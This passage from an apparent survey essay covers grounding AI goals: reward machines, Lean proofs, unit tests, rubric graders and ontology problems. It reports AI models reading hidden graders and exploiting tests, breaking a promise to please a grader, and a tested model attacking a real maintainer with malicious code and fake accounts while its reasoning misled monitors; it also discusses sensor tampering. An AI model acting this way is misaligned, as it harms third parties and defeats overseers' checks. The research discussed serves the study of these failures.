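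This is strong evidence that composition saves data, but much weaker evidence that the method can connect symbols to a real room, because perception was easy in both worlds. The grid's "images" mark the colour and shape in each cell directly, and DrawerWorld gives the agent the positions of the boxes as numbers, so L̂ never had to find a box in a photograph. The baselines were also small networks trained from scratch on little data, which favours composition, so the comparison doesn't show how a large pretrained model would do.

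The agent also has to practise each new goal from scratch, for between 2.5 and 20 million steps depending on the task, although the goal needs no new labels. Training a DrawerWorld policy took up to 16 hours on one graphics card.

### Where the rule for "and" goes wrong

Suppose the agent should reach a red triangle, with the condition "red and triangle". It stands two steps from a red circle and three steps from a green triangle, and the grid contains no red triangle at all. With the discount of 0.97 that Li and colleagues use in GeoGrid,

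V(red) = 0.97² ≈ 0.94, V(triangle) = 0.97³ ≈ 0.91, so V(red and triangle) ≈ min(0.94, 0.91) = 0.91.

The true value is 0, but the rule scores the agent as almost there because it measures how close each property is, not whether one object has both.

Li and colleagues prove that the min rule never gives too low a value, and that its overestimate is most extreme when two conditions can't hold together. The max rule can give too low a value. For example, "the drawer is open or not open" is true immediately, but if each half could take a while to bring about, the rule would give it a value that reflects a delay. The Boolean task algebra avoids the problem with "and" by learning a separate value for each end state, which requires a list of end states.

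In GeoGrid itself a red triangle always exists, so the error is milder. If the agent stands between a red circle and a green triangle, one step from each, and the red triangle is ten steps away, the rule gives 0.97 while the true value is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. Walking towards the red triangle lowers the estimate at first, so the bonus discourages the first few steps in the right direction.

The damage is limited because the rule affects only the bonus. The machine gives its own reward when L̂ outputs "red" and "triangle" on the same square, and standing between two wrong objects never triggers this reward. The standard bonus, which includes the discount γ, also cancels out over an episode and doesn't change which policy is best. Li and colleagues left out γ because the agents learned significantly better without it, though they acknowledge that this gives up some theoretical guarantees. Without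 γ, the bonuses no longer cancel completely, and an agent can gain slightly by staying where the estimate is too high.

Their experiments don't test the rule for "and" hard, so they give little evidence of how much it matters. A simpler bonus that depends only on the machine's state, and so doesn't use "min", did almost as well on all four grid tasks. On every DrawerWorld task, the method succeeded with the full bonus and scored 0 without it, but holding the red box and picking up the three boxes involve only one proposition at a time. The results do support learning a progress signal for each proposition.

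### What the method still needs from people

One limit Li and colleagues name is that the vocabulary is fixed when the recordings are labeled. Adding a proposition such as "touching the vase" means relabeling the recordings and retraining L̂. They suggest that future versions could represent propositions as text, which might let an agent handle words close to ones it knows.

The method also needs someone or something to produce the labels. In the experiments, a handwritten labelling function produced them from the simulator's data, although the method is supposed to make such a function unnecessary. The researchers expect crowdsourced labels or self-supervised learning to replace it. That seems feasible for a robot with 350 recordings, but it is less clear how well L̂ would work if the people labelling them disagreed about whether a box tilted off the table counts as "lifted".

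That ambiguity is itself a limitation. A reward machine specifies exactly how its propositions combine, but the goal it defines is still vague or wrong wherever the propositions are. Li and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit the difference between its own interpretation and what a person meant. Because the agent trains on L̂'s output and receives no outside reward, nothing during training would correct the mismatch.

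### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

A vision-language model can extend the fixed vocabulary by proposing new symbols. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gives such a model a recording from the environment, the robot's goal and its existing predicates, and asks for a small set of essential new ones. The prompt rules out predicates with "and", "or" or "not" built in, which keeps the symbols basic and leaves composition to the planning language.

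The model proposes more predicates than the robot needs, so a program selects a subset. It scores a subset higher if a planner using it finds plans similar to successful demonstrations and needs less computation to find them. In the experiments, asking the model for candidates once, from the initial demonstrations, was sufficient, although the model did have existing predicates to build on.

The score measures whether a predicate is useful for planning, not whether it matches the meaning of its name. Suppose that in every demonstration the ball drops into a deep bin and disappears from view. A predicate that is true whenever the ball is out of sight would then support the same plans as `in` and get the same score. The two predicates would differ only when the robot rolled the ball behind a shelf, where it would be out of sight but not in the bin.

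*ExoPredicator* also simplifies perception, because it focuses on learning a model of a changing world. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) cites two 2024 papers that address perception, one on inventing predicates directly from pixels and one on learning them from feedback that people give in words. With such feedback, a person could at least tell the robot that a ball behind the shelf is not in the bin.

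## Stated goals for language models and software agents

Many agents work on proofs, programs and documents rather than physical objects. Part of the grounding problem disappears for them because their material already consists of symbols. More of it disappears when an exact rule can decide success, and formal mathematics is the most favourable case.

### Goals that a proof checker can settle

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof, so a theorem stated in Lean specifies a goal with an exact test of success. Lean is also expressive enough that a single statement can cover all complex numbers, which makes conditions such as "never" and "for every" easy to write.

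In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed it. People could therefore know that the proof reached its goal without following the whole argument.

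Harnad's dictionary, in which each entry leads only to more symbols, is enough for this purpose, because a proof concerns only what its definitions introduce. What people still have to check is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Gomes and Kontorovich, in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, gave an early version in one line:

(Re s ∈ (0,1)) ∧ (eta s = 0) → (Re s = 1/2)

The hypothesis is normally about the zeta function, ζ. Every zero of ζ whose real part lies between 0 and 1 should have a real part of exactly 1/2. The line above mentions a different function, η, so a reader has to work out whether the claim is the same. The two functions are related by

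η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s).

The factor in brackets is zero only at certain points with real part 1, so η and ζ have the same zeros where the real part is between 0 and 1. The line is therefore right, but it would be false with "above 0" in place of "between 0 and 1", because η is zero at s = 1 + 2πi/ln 2 and ζ is not.

A more obvious definition of ζ(s), the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, can also make the formal statement wrong. The sum equals ζ(s) where the real part of s is above 1, but it doesn't converge where the real part is between 0 and 1. Mathlib, Lean's main library, gives such sums the value 0 so that every expression has a value. Under this definition, ζ would be 0 everywhere in that region, and the hypothesis would be trivially false. The kernel would accept a correct disproof of either faulty statement, but mathematicians would learn nothing about the Riemann hypothesis from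 it.

The reader also has to check the definitions the statement depends on. For the η version, DIMACS's *Introduction to Formalization* shows a chain of definitions from absolute values through Cauchy sequences to the real and complex numbers, and then to η. Gomes and Kontorovich also took some properties of these numbers as axioms, and a false axiom would let somebody prove anything.

Shared libraries make this easier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, along with a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Proving known theorems like Dirichlet's helps test the definitions of these functions, since the proof would probably have failed if a definition were badly wrong. It also helps that people wrote the statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so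 they could not have adjusted it to fit one.

This exactness does not extend to goals about things outside Lean. According to Lean's website, AWS verifies Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what, by writing a model of Cedar in Lean and proving security properties of the model. AWS then uses differential testing, running the model and the production code on the same inputs and looking for different outputs. The proof covers every input to the model, but the evidence that the production code matches the model is limited to the inputs AWS tried.

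### Unit tests in place of the user's intent

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix a reported bug in a program. The bug report describes the goal in words, and the project's tests act as an implicit reward function. A unit test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

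Suppose a user asks for a function that lists log files for deletion: "every file older than 30 days, but never one marked keep". Each file has a name, an age in days and a mark, and the user supplies two tests:

```python
assert to_delete([("a.log", 45, False), ("b.log", 10, False)]) == ["a.log"]
assert to_delete([("a.log", 45, False), ("c.log", 90, True)])  == ["a.log"]
```

This function passes both:

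```python
def to_delete(files):
    return [name for name, age, keep in files if age > 30][:1]
```

It ignores the mark and returns the first old file in the list. If `c.log` comes first, the user loses a file marked for keeping. A function that always returns `["a.log"]` also passes.

The computer compared the outputs without error, so the grounding worked in the narrow sense, but the tests express too little. A unit test, like a target photograph, is easy to compare with what the program did, but it shows a single case, whereas "never" covers all of them. Adding tests helps less than one might hope. Suppose a function uses ten yes-or-no facts about a file to decide whether to delete it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so 100 different tests leave the answers for 924 inputs unspecified, and 2⁹²⁴ different functions pass every test.

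Programmers can instead test a rule, such as that no returned file has the mark, on thousands of random inputs. This kind of rule is a formula containing "always", and somebody has to think of it. Programmers can also hide the tests so that an agent can't write code to fit them.

Hiding the tests doesn't always work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that when the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The detected rate is a lower limit on the actual rate and depends on how carefully the evaluators looked.

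Højmark and colleagues measured a related behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. In up to a third of attempts on some evaluations, the model searched for the grader or read it. In one case it found a hidden grading file that checked for a certain text-processing pattern, and added that pattern to code that didn't need it. Unlike a robot, which can only fool its camera, a software agent may be able to read the rule that scores it, because the grader can be part of its environment.

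### Written principles and a model that applies them

For an essay or a piece of advice, nobody can write a unit test. Developers can write down what they want in sentences and let a second language model apply them. In outline, the training works like this:

1. People write a set of principles or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points.
2. The model in training writes several answers to each request.
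3. A grader model reads the request, the answers and the criteria, and judges each answer.
4. The program turns the judgements into a number, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

"Unless" and "never" are easy to express in language in the first step, but the fourth step reduces everything to a number again. For example, a rubric for research summaries might give 4 points for reporting the main finding, 1 for brevity and 1 for plain language, and deduct 3 for an invented source. A model that can't find the source may write an honest summary without the finding, which earns 2 points. If it reports the finding with an invented source, it earns 6 − 3 = 3. "Never invent a source" has become a deduction that other points can outweigh, like the penalty for touching the vase.

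The developers could give any answer with an invented source a score of 0. That restores the meaning of "never" if the grader notices the invention. If the grader catches a fraction p of invented sources, inventing one earns 6(1 − p) points on average, which is more than 2 whenever p is below two thirds.

Training on verbal judgements can bring large gains. Tayal and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on people's preferences, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That evidence is old, and the judgements came from people rather than from a model with a rubric. They also cite Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic, to show that models can evaluate answers against written principles. In their survey, feedback from a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than a model's own criticism did, and self-correction got worse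 when the critic had the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. A rubric can't fix this if the gap in knowledge that caused an error also leads the critic to approve it.

There are signs that models learn about their graders during training. According to Højmark and colleagues, early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. Even where the model wrote nothing about grading, a monitor of its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is better evidence than the written speculation because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. None of these findings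 is specific to graders that apply a written rubric.

### What the developer wants against what the grader rewards

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore created cases where the two differ. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

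They could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise a test. GPT-5.5 did the latter, and wrote code in the style that users supposedly preferred. The researchers instead changed the models' beliefs by further training:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, from a fictional world where the grader wants one thing and another party wants the opposite.
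2. Generate a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe what each party prefers and never how an AI behaves, so the model can't just imitate them. The second party matters because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the measure as

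grader gap = rate(f | grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − rate(f | grader wants not-f, other party wants f),

where f is the behaviour in question.

In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by using it. The other party was OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often two versions of o3 from the same training run broke the promise:

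| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version chose what the grader rewarded in both columns, including the one where this required keeping its promise. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, and then broke its promise. It therefore acted against leadership's stated wish after recalling that wish in words.

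The 87% rate was close to the late version's rate before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a much larger effect. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also used preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap grew between the early and late versions, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that the late version had merely become better at absorbing documents, although the growth in the grader gap was clear on some task sets and uncertain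 on others.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other task sets, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that copy. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That training raised the grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

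The o3 versions had received no safety training, and newer models have replaced o3, so the 87% figure doesn't estimate how a released model behaves. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which pushed the early version's rate well below its starting level in both conditions. A large gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value the approval itself or use it to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks.

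### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

The grader in Højmark and colleagues' experiment was fictional, but a real incident occurred in July 2026 while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

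In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The task had the same form as "put the red ball in the bin and never touch the vase". The first half was to get the flag, which a computer can check by comparing two strings. The second half was to stay within the exercise, which required the model to judge whether a person on the internet was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 called the people it attacked "personas", so a simple explanation would be that it misjudged this.

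In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by replaying the run. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. With each version, they either let the model continue, with a simulator producing the responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

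After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 additions it still continued the attack in every run. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, as did carrying one out. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Judging a sentence correctly is therefore different from following it, and the two need different tests. A researcher can test judgement by changing the facts and seeing whether the model's answers change, and test behaviour by changing the same facts and seeing whether its actions change. Mythos 5 mostly passed the first test and failed the second, so its correct answers were poor evidence of what it would do. This result is relevant to the dispute over whether understanding human values is enough for alignment.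 The explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, although 16 facts that implied it had stopped none. The model apparently had much more trouble applying a general limit to a specific case than following a direct order.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch in five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

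One of several possible explanations for the mismatch is that the model never made the judgement during the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The answer to a direct question shows what the model can work out when prompted, but may not reflect what it considered while it worked.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as a different explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often argued from evidence that proved nothing. In 90% of its answers it cited the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the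 attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as it went further into the task, though the evidence had not changed. On this reading, the model's behaviour does follow its judgement, but the task distorts that judgement. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

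The model may also have suspected that the replay was a simulation, which it was. Attacking a simulated person harms nobody, though it still breaks the limits of the task. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. They think the problem is small for Mythos 5.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles that a more capable model could get past, such as a failure to create an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

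Newer Claude models did much better, but they also recognised far more often that somebody might be testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from this awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If it is awareness, the newer models would resemble the late version of o3, which kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

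A model that supervises other models can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic investigated four earlier incidents in which the instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In one of them, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that understands the rule "flag attacks on real people" will still miss an attack if it relies on the attacker's own account of who is real. Similarly, a visual reward model can recognise that a drawer is opening but miss that it is the wrong drawer.

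## Whether a concept in the goal picks out the right thing in the world

A detector for `in` can be right in every case anyone has checked and still respond to the wrong thing, such as the camera's picture of the ball instead of the ball itself. The difference appears only when an agent can change the picture without moving the ball. Rewards and target images have the same problem, although they seem safe from it because they arrive in the same form as the agent's measurements. That form means they specify only what the agent should measure, not what should be true in the world.

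### An agent that can edit its own camera image

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the environment and the agent's sensors, and it runs whatever program the agent gives it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d. If the true observation is oᵉ, the agent receives

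o = d(oᵉ).

At first d changes nothing. Later the agent could choose a program that outputs a picture of the ball in the bin, whatever happens in the room. Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents, all with unlimited computing power, would do something like this:

| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward that arrives with each observation | Yes |
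| Goal-seeking | Passing a fixed test on its observations, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses about the environment that it rules out | Not consistently |

Let P be the probability the reinforcement learning agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from leaving the box alone if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box can output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly sooner. This threshold is 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and 91% if r̄ is 0.9.

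The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower P. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If honest work takes ten steps and a sequence of three faked observations would pass the test, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

Goals other than target photographs can also be tests on observations. A formula such as `F in` is one if the labelling function works from camera images, and so is a sentence that a success detector judges from video. Greater expressiveness doesn't help, because a faked film of a careful robot satisfies the formula about the ball and the vase however carefully a designer writes it.

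The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it would learn nothing new about the room from images it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But an agent whose goal is to find out as much as possible is of little use to a designer who wants the ball put in the bin.

These arguments apply to ideal agents that weigh every plan and have explored enough to suspect that the box exists. A policy trained by trial and error has to come across the tampering before training can reinforce it. A robot arm in a locked room may never discover how to tamper, but a software agent has more opportunities, as o3's searches for its own grader suggest.

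One response is to define the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. If the agent scores a plan by where the ball is in its model, faking a picture doesn't raise the score, because the ball is still on the floor in the model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach, which Hibbard had set out in 2012, but adds that the model has to be accurate. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer because their model is wrong is in worse trouble than an agent with a faked reward. The approach also requires someone to specify which part of the model represents the ball, which is easy if a programmer wrote the model but much harder if the agent learned it or may later replace it.

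### Diamonds without atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines this difficulty using the deliberately simple goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. (Arbital is a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.) The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, so the goal is not vague in the way that "act safely" is.

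Suppose the agent considers every computer program that might be producing its camera images, and relies on those that predict the images best. One of these programs might contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom. But the designers can interpret only the program's output, the predicted image, and have no rule for finding which part of the model represents carbon. If they reward images of diamonds instead, the agent can earn the reward by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

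Suppose instead that the designers allow only models in a format they understand. Each model is a collection of atoms, and each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then a short program that counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

This works until the agent's physics has to change. In Arbital's example, the designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and the agent later observes effects that depend on nuclei. It can't switch to nuclear physics because none of the permitted models contains a proton. The simplest permitted model that fits the data describes a world with an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world that contains the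 computer. It is unclear what the agent would do in the real world, but real diamonds would not count toward its goal.

A sensible chemist would conclude that carbon had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it. The step can also require a choice that the old goal doesn't settle. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't specify whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking how much of our concern for people should extend to chimpanzees, which have only some of the mental abilities that make up a person.

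Designers would probably face this problem long before an agent discovered new physics. An agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, or a robot's builders may retrain its model so that it stores the ball's location differently. A program that reads the old variable would then return something else.

### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method for very small models. The agent has an old model with a utility function U, which gives a value to each of its states, and a new model that predicts better. The method looks for a map φ that turns each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new state's value is then the average

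U′(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) U(s₀), summed over all old states s₀.

To find φ, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction and chooses the two together so that each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the outcome back should give nearly the same result as taking the action directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

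In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells, and the best map from ten runs of the search was:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
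| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end of the old corridor corresponds to the right end of the new one, so the goal carries over. A goal of standing in the second cell would carry over less well. The map gives new cell 2 a value of 1 and the middle cell 0.503, but a designer who had put a charging point in the second cell would not want to give half credit for standing beside it. The map depends only on how the two models behave, not on why the designer cared about the cell.

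De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and, for large models, computationally intractable. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Because φ must map every new state to something, the method always returns a translation, even if the old concept has no real counterpart.

A concept in the goal may often have only an inexact counterpart, or none. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which contain people and trees, and not in the underlying physics. Models at different levels don't line up perfectly, so an agent that uses several of them has to translate between them even if its model of physics never changes.

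Arbital also discusses restricting the agent to models that describe causes, and identifying diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This is promising, but the camera and the photographer also cause those pictures. Another remedy is for the agent to ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would then need a definition of "programmer" that still works after the same change of model.

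A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the example is misleading because it encourages people to write down a model by hand and mark the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that if an agent learns from experience what "programmer" refers to, the same learning process should find the programmers again under new physics. This seems right about changes in physics, and it is closer to how engineers build AI systems today. But whether the concept picks out the right thing then depends entirely on what the agent first learned from its experience.

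### The pointers problem

De Blanc's translation is between two models that belong to one agent. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers a person and an AI, each with a different model of the world. The argument has four steps:

1. People value things that they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, meaning quantities in a model that nobody observes directly.
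2. People value how these things really are. Someone who hopes that a person missing for ten years is living happily would not be satisfied by a forged letter, and may never learn the truth.
3. The variable belongs to the person's own model. The AI's model may contain nothing like it, and nor may the world. A person can value the happiness of ghosts.
4. The AI therefore needs a rule that says which things in the world, if any, the person's variables correspond to. Without one, it isn't clear what learning the person's values would even mean.

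An AI that uses the person's model of the world inherits that model's errors, but a better model may not contain the variable that the person values.

Wentworth's main example is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they rank other worlds higher because the pictures happen not to show the killing. The AI may then learn that people prefer massacres that stay out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but nobody can predict all of an action's consequences. Some actions don't fit into people's models at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a medieval thinker's. Watching what people choose also leaves gaps, because choices don't reveal how much people value the happiness of those they never affect.

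### Two models of a smile

Data can fail to determine the valued variable. For example, a care robot might have the goal of keeping a resident happy but observe only whether she smiles in the morning and in the evening.

In model A, happiness causes the smiles. She is happy on half of all days. On a happy day she smiles at each visit with probability 0.9, and on an unhappy day with probability 0.1. In model B, the smiles depend with the same probabilities on whether she is in a polite mood, and her happiness is a separate coin toss that affects neither smile.

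| Smiles | Probability in both models | Chance that she is happy, model A | Chance that she is happy, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning and evening | 0.41 | 99% | 50% |
| Morning only | 0.09 | 50% | 50% |
| Evening only | 0.09 | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 0.41 | 1% | 50% |

No record of smiles, however long, can distinguish the two models. But after two smiles, a robot with model A would move on to the next resident, while a robot with model B would still have no idea how she was. A third model, consisting only of the four probabilities in the second column, would predict equally well but contain no variable for the goal to refer to.

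Other kinds of data may help. If visits from her grandchildren make her happy, model A predicts more smiles on those days and model B doesn't. But whoever runs this test must already know that the visits make her happy, and can't learn that from the smiles.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that rule out a mismatch. They also start with two agents that make the same predictions from different latent variables, and prove when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable has to explain all of the correlation between different parts of the data, and each part has to be enough to work out the variable's value. The temperature of a bath is a good candidate, since it explains why thermometers at the two ends agree, and either thermometer is enough to measure it. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions are only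 approximately met.

In the care example, happiness in model A nearly meets these conditions, especially if the robot makes many visits a day. But its counterpart in model B is the polite mood, which predicts smiles in the same way. If model B is true, the translation works and the robot pursues politeness. The theorems can show that two models share a variable, which is better than searching for a map and hoping it is right, but they don't show that the variable is the one a person cares about.

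This work is at an early stage. *The Plan* (2025), a progress report on the same research, describes natural latents as the first mathematical piece of a future theory. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) finds big gaps in the literature, including a shortage of precisely worked examples.

### Have language models already learned what people value?

Much of this theory dates from before language models could answer moral questions sensibly. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 made part of the problem look much easier. The argument concerns a long-standing warning from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that human values are too complex to write down. In a parable by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way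 that harms her. GPT-4 would have recognised this as a bad outcome.

Barnett claims that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. Programmers could then use a successor of GPT-4 as a "human value function", the part that nobody knew how to write. Barnett is claiming more than that GPT-4 contains information about human values, but not that it cares about them.

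Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that they expected any sufficiently capable AI to understand what people want. They say the hard part is getting human values to direct what the AI does, because a system that predicts human judgements perfectly may still pursue something else. Yudkowsky adds that the complexity of those values matters because they have to get into the system's preferences, which is harder than getting them into its predictions.

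Some of the dispute is about what MIRI's researchers used to believe. Barnett cites talks from 2016 and 2017 in which they presented specifying the objective as a serious difficulty of its own, which is a plausible reading. A year after the post, Barnett regretted its careless wording and restated its main point, that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, whereas the machines in the old thought experiments followed a flawed goal to the letter.

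The more important disagreement is over how much a good judge of values helps. An agent's program can now contain the line "ask the language model whether this is good", which refers to something very complicated in a few words. Critics answered that a program could just as well dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the agent and follow its reasoning at every step.

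Critics also pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to refer to, including the wrong ones. Suppose that each extra bit needed to specify a goal makes training half as likely to produce it. If "what people value" takes 30 bits and "what the grader approves" takes 20, training is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to produce the second. If a better model shortened both descriptions by 15 bits, the ratio would stay the same. Learning from human text would make the intended goal relatively more likely only if it shortened that goal's description more than the other's. Nobody has measured these lengths for a real model, so the argument shows only that a good understanding of the world isn't enough to make training produce the intended goal.

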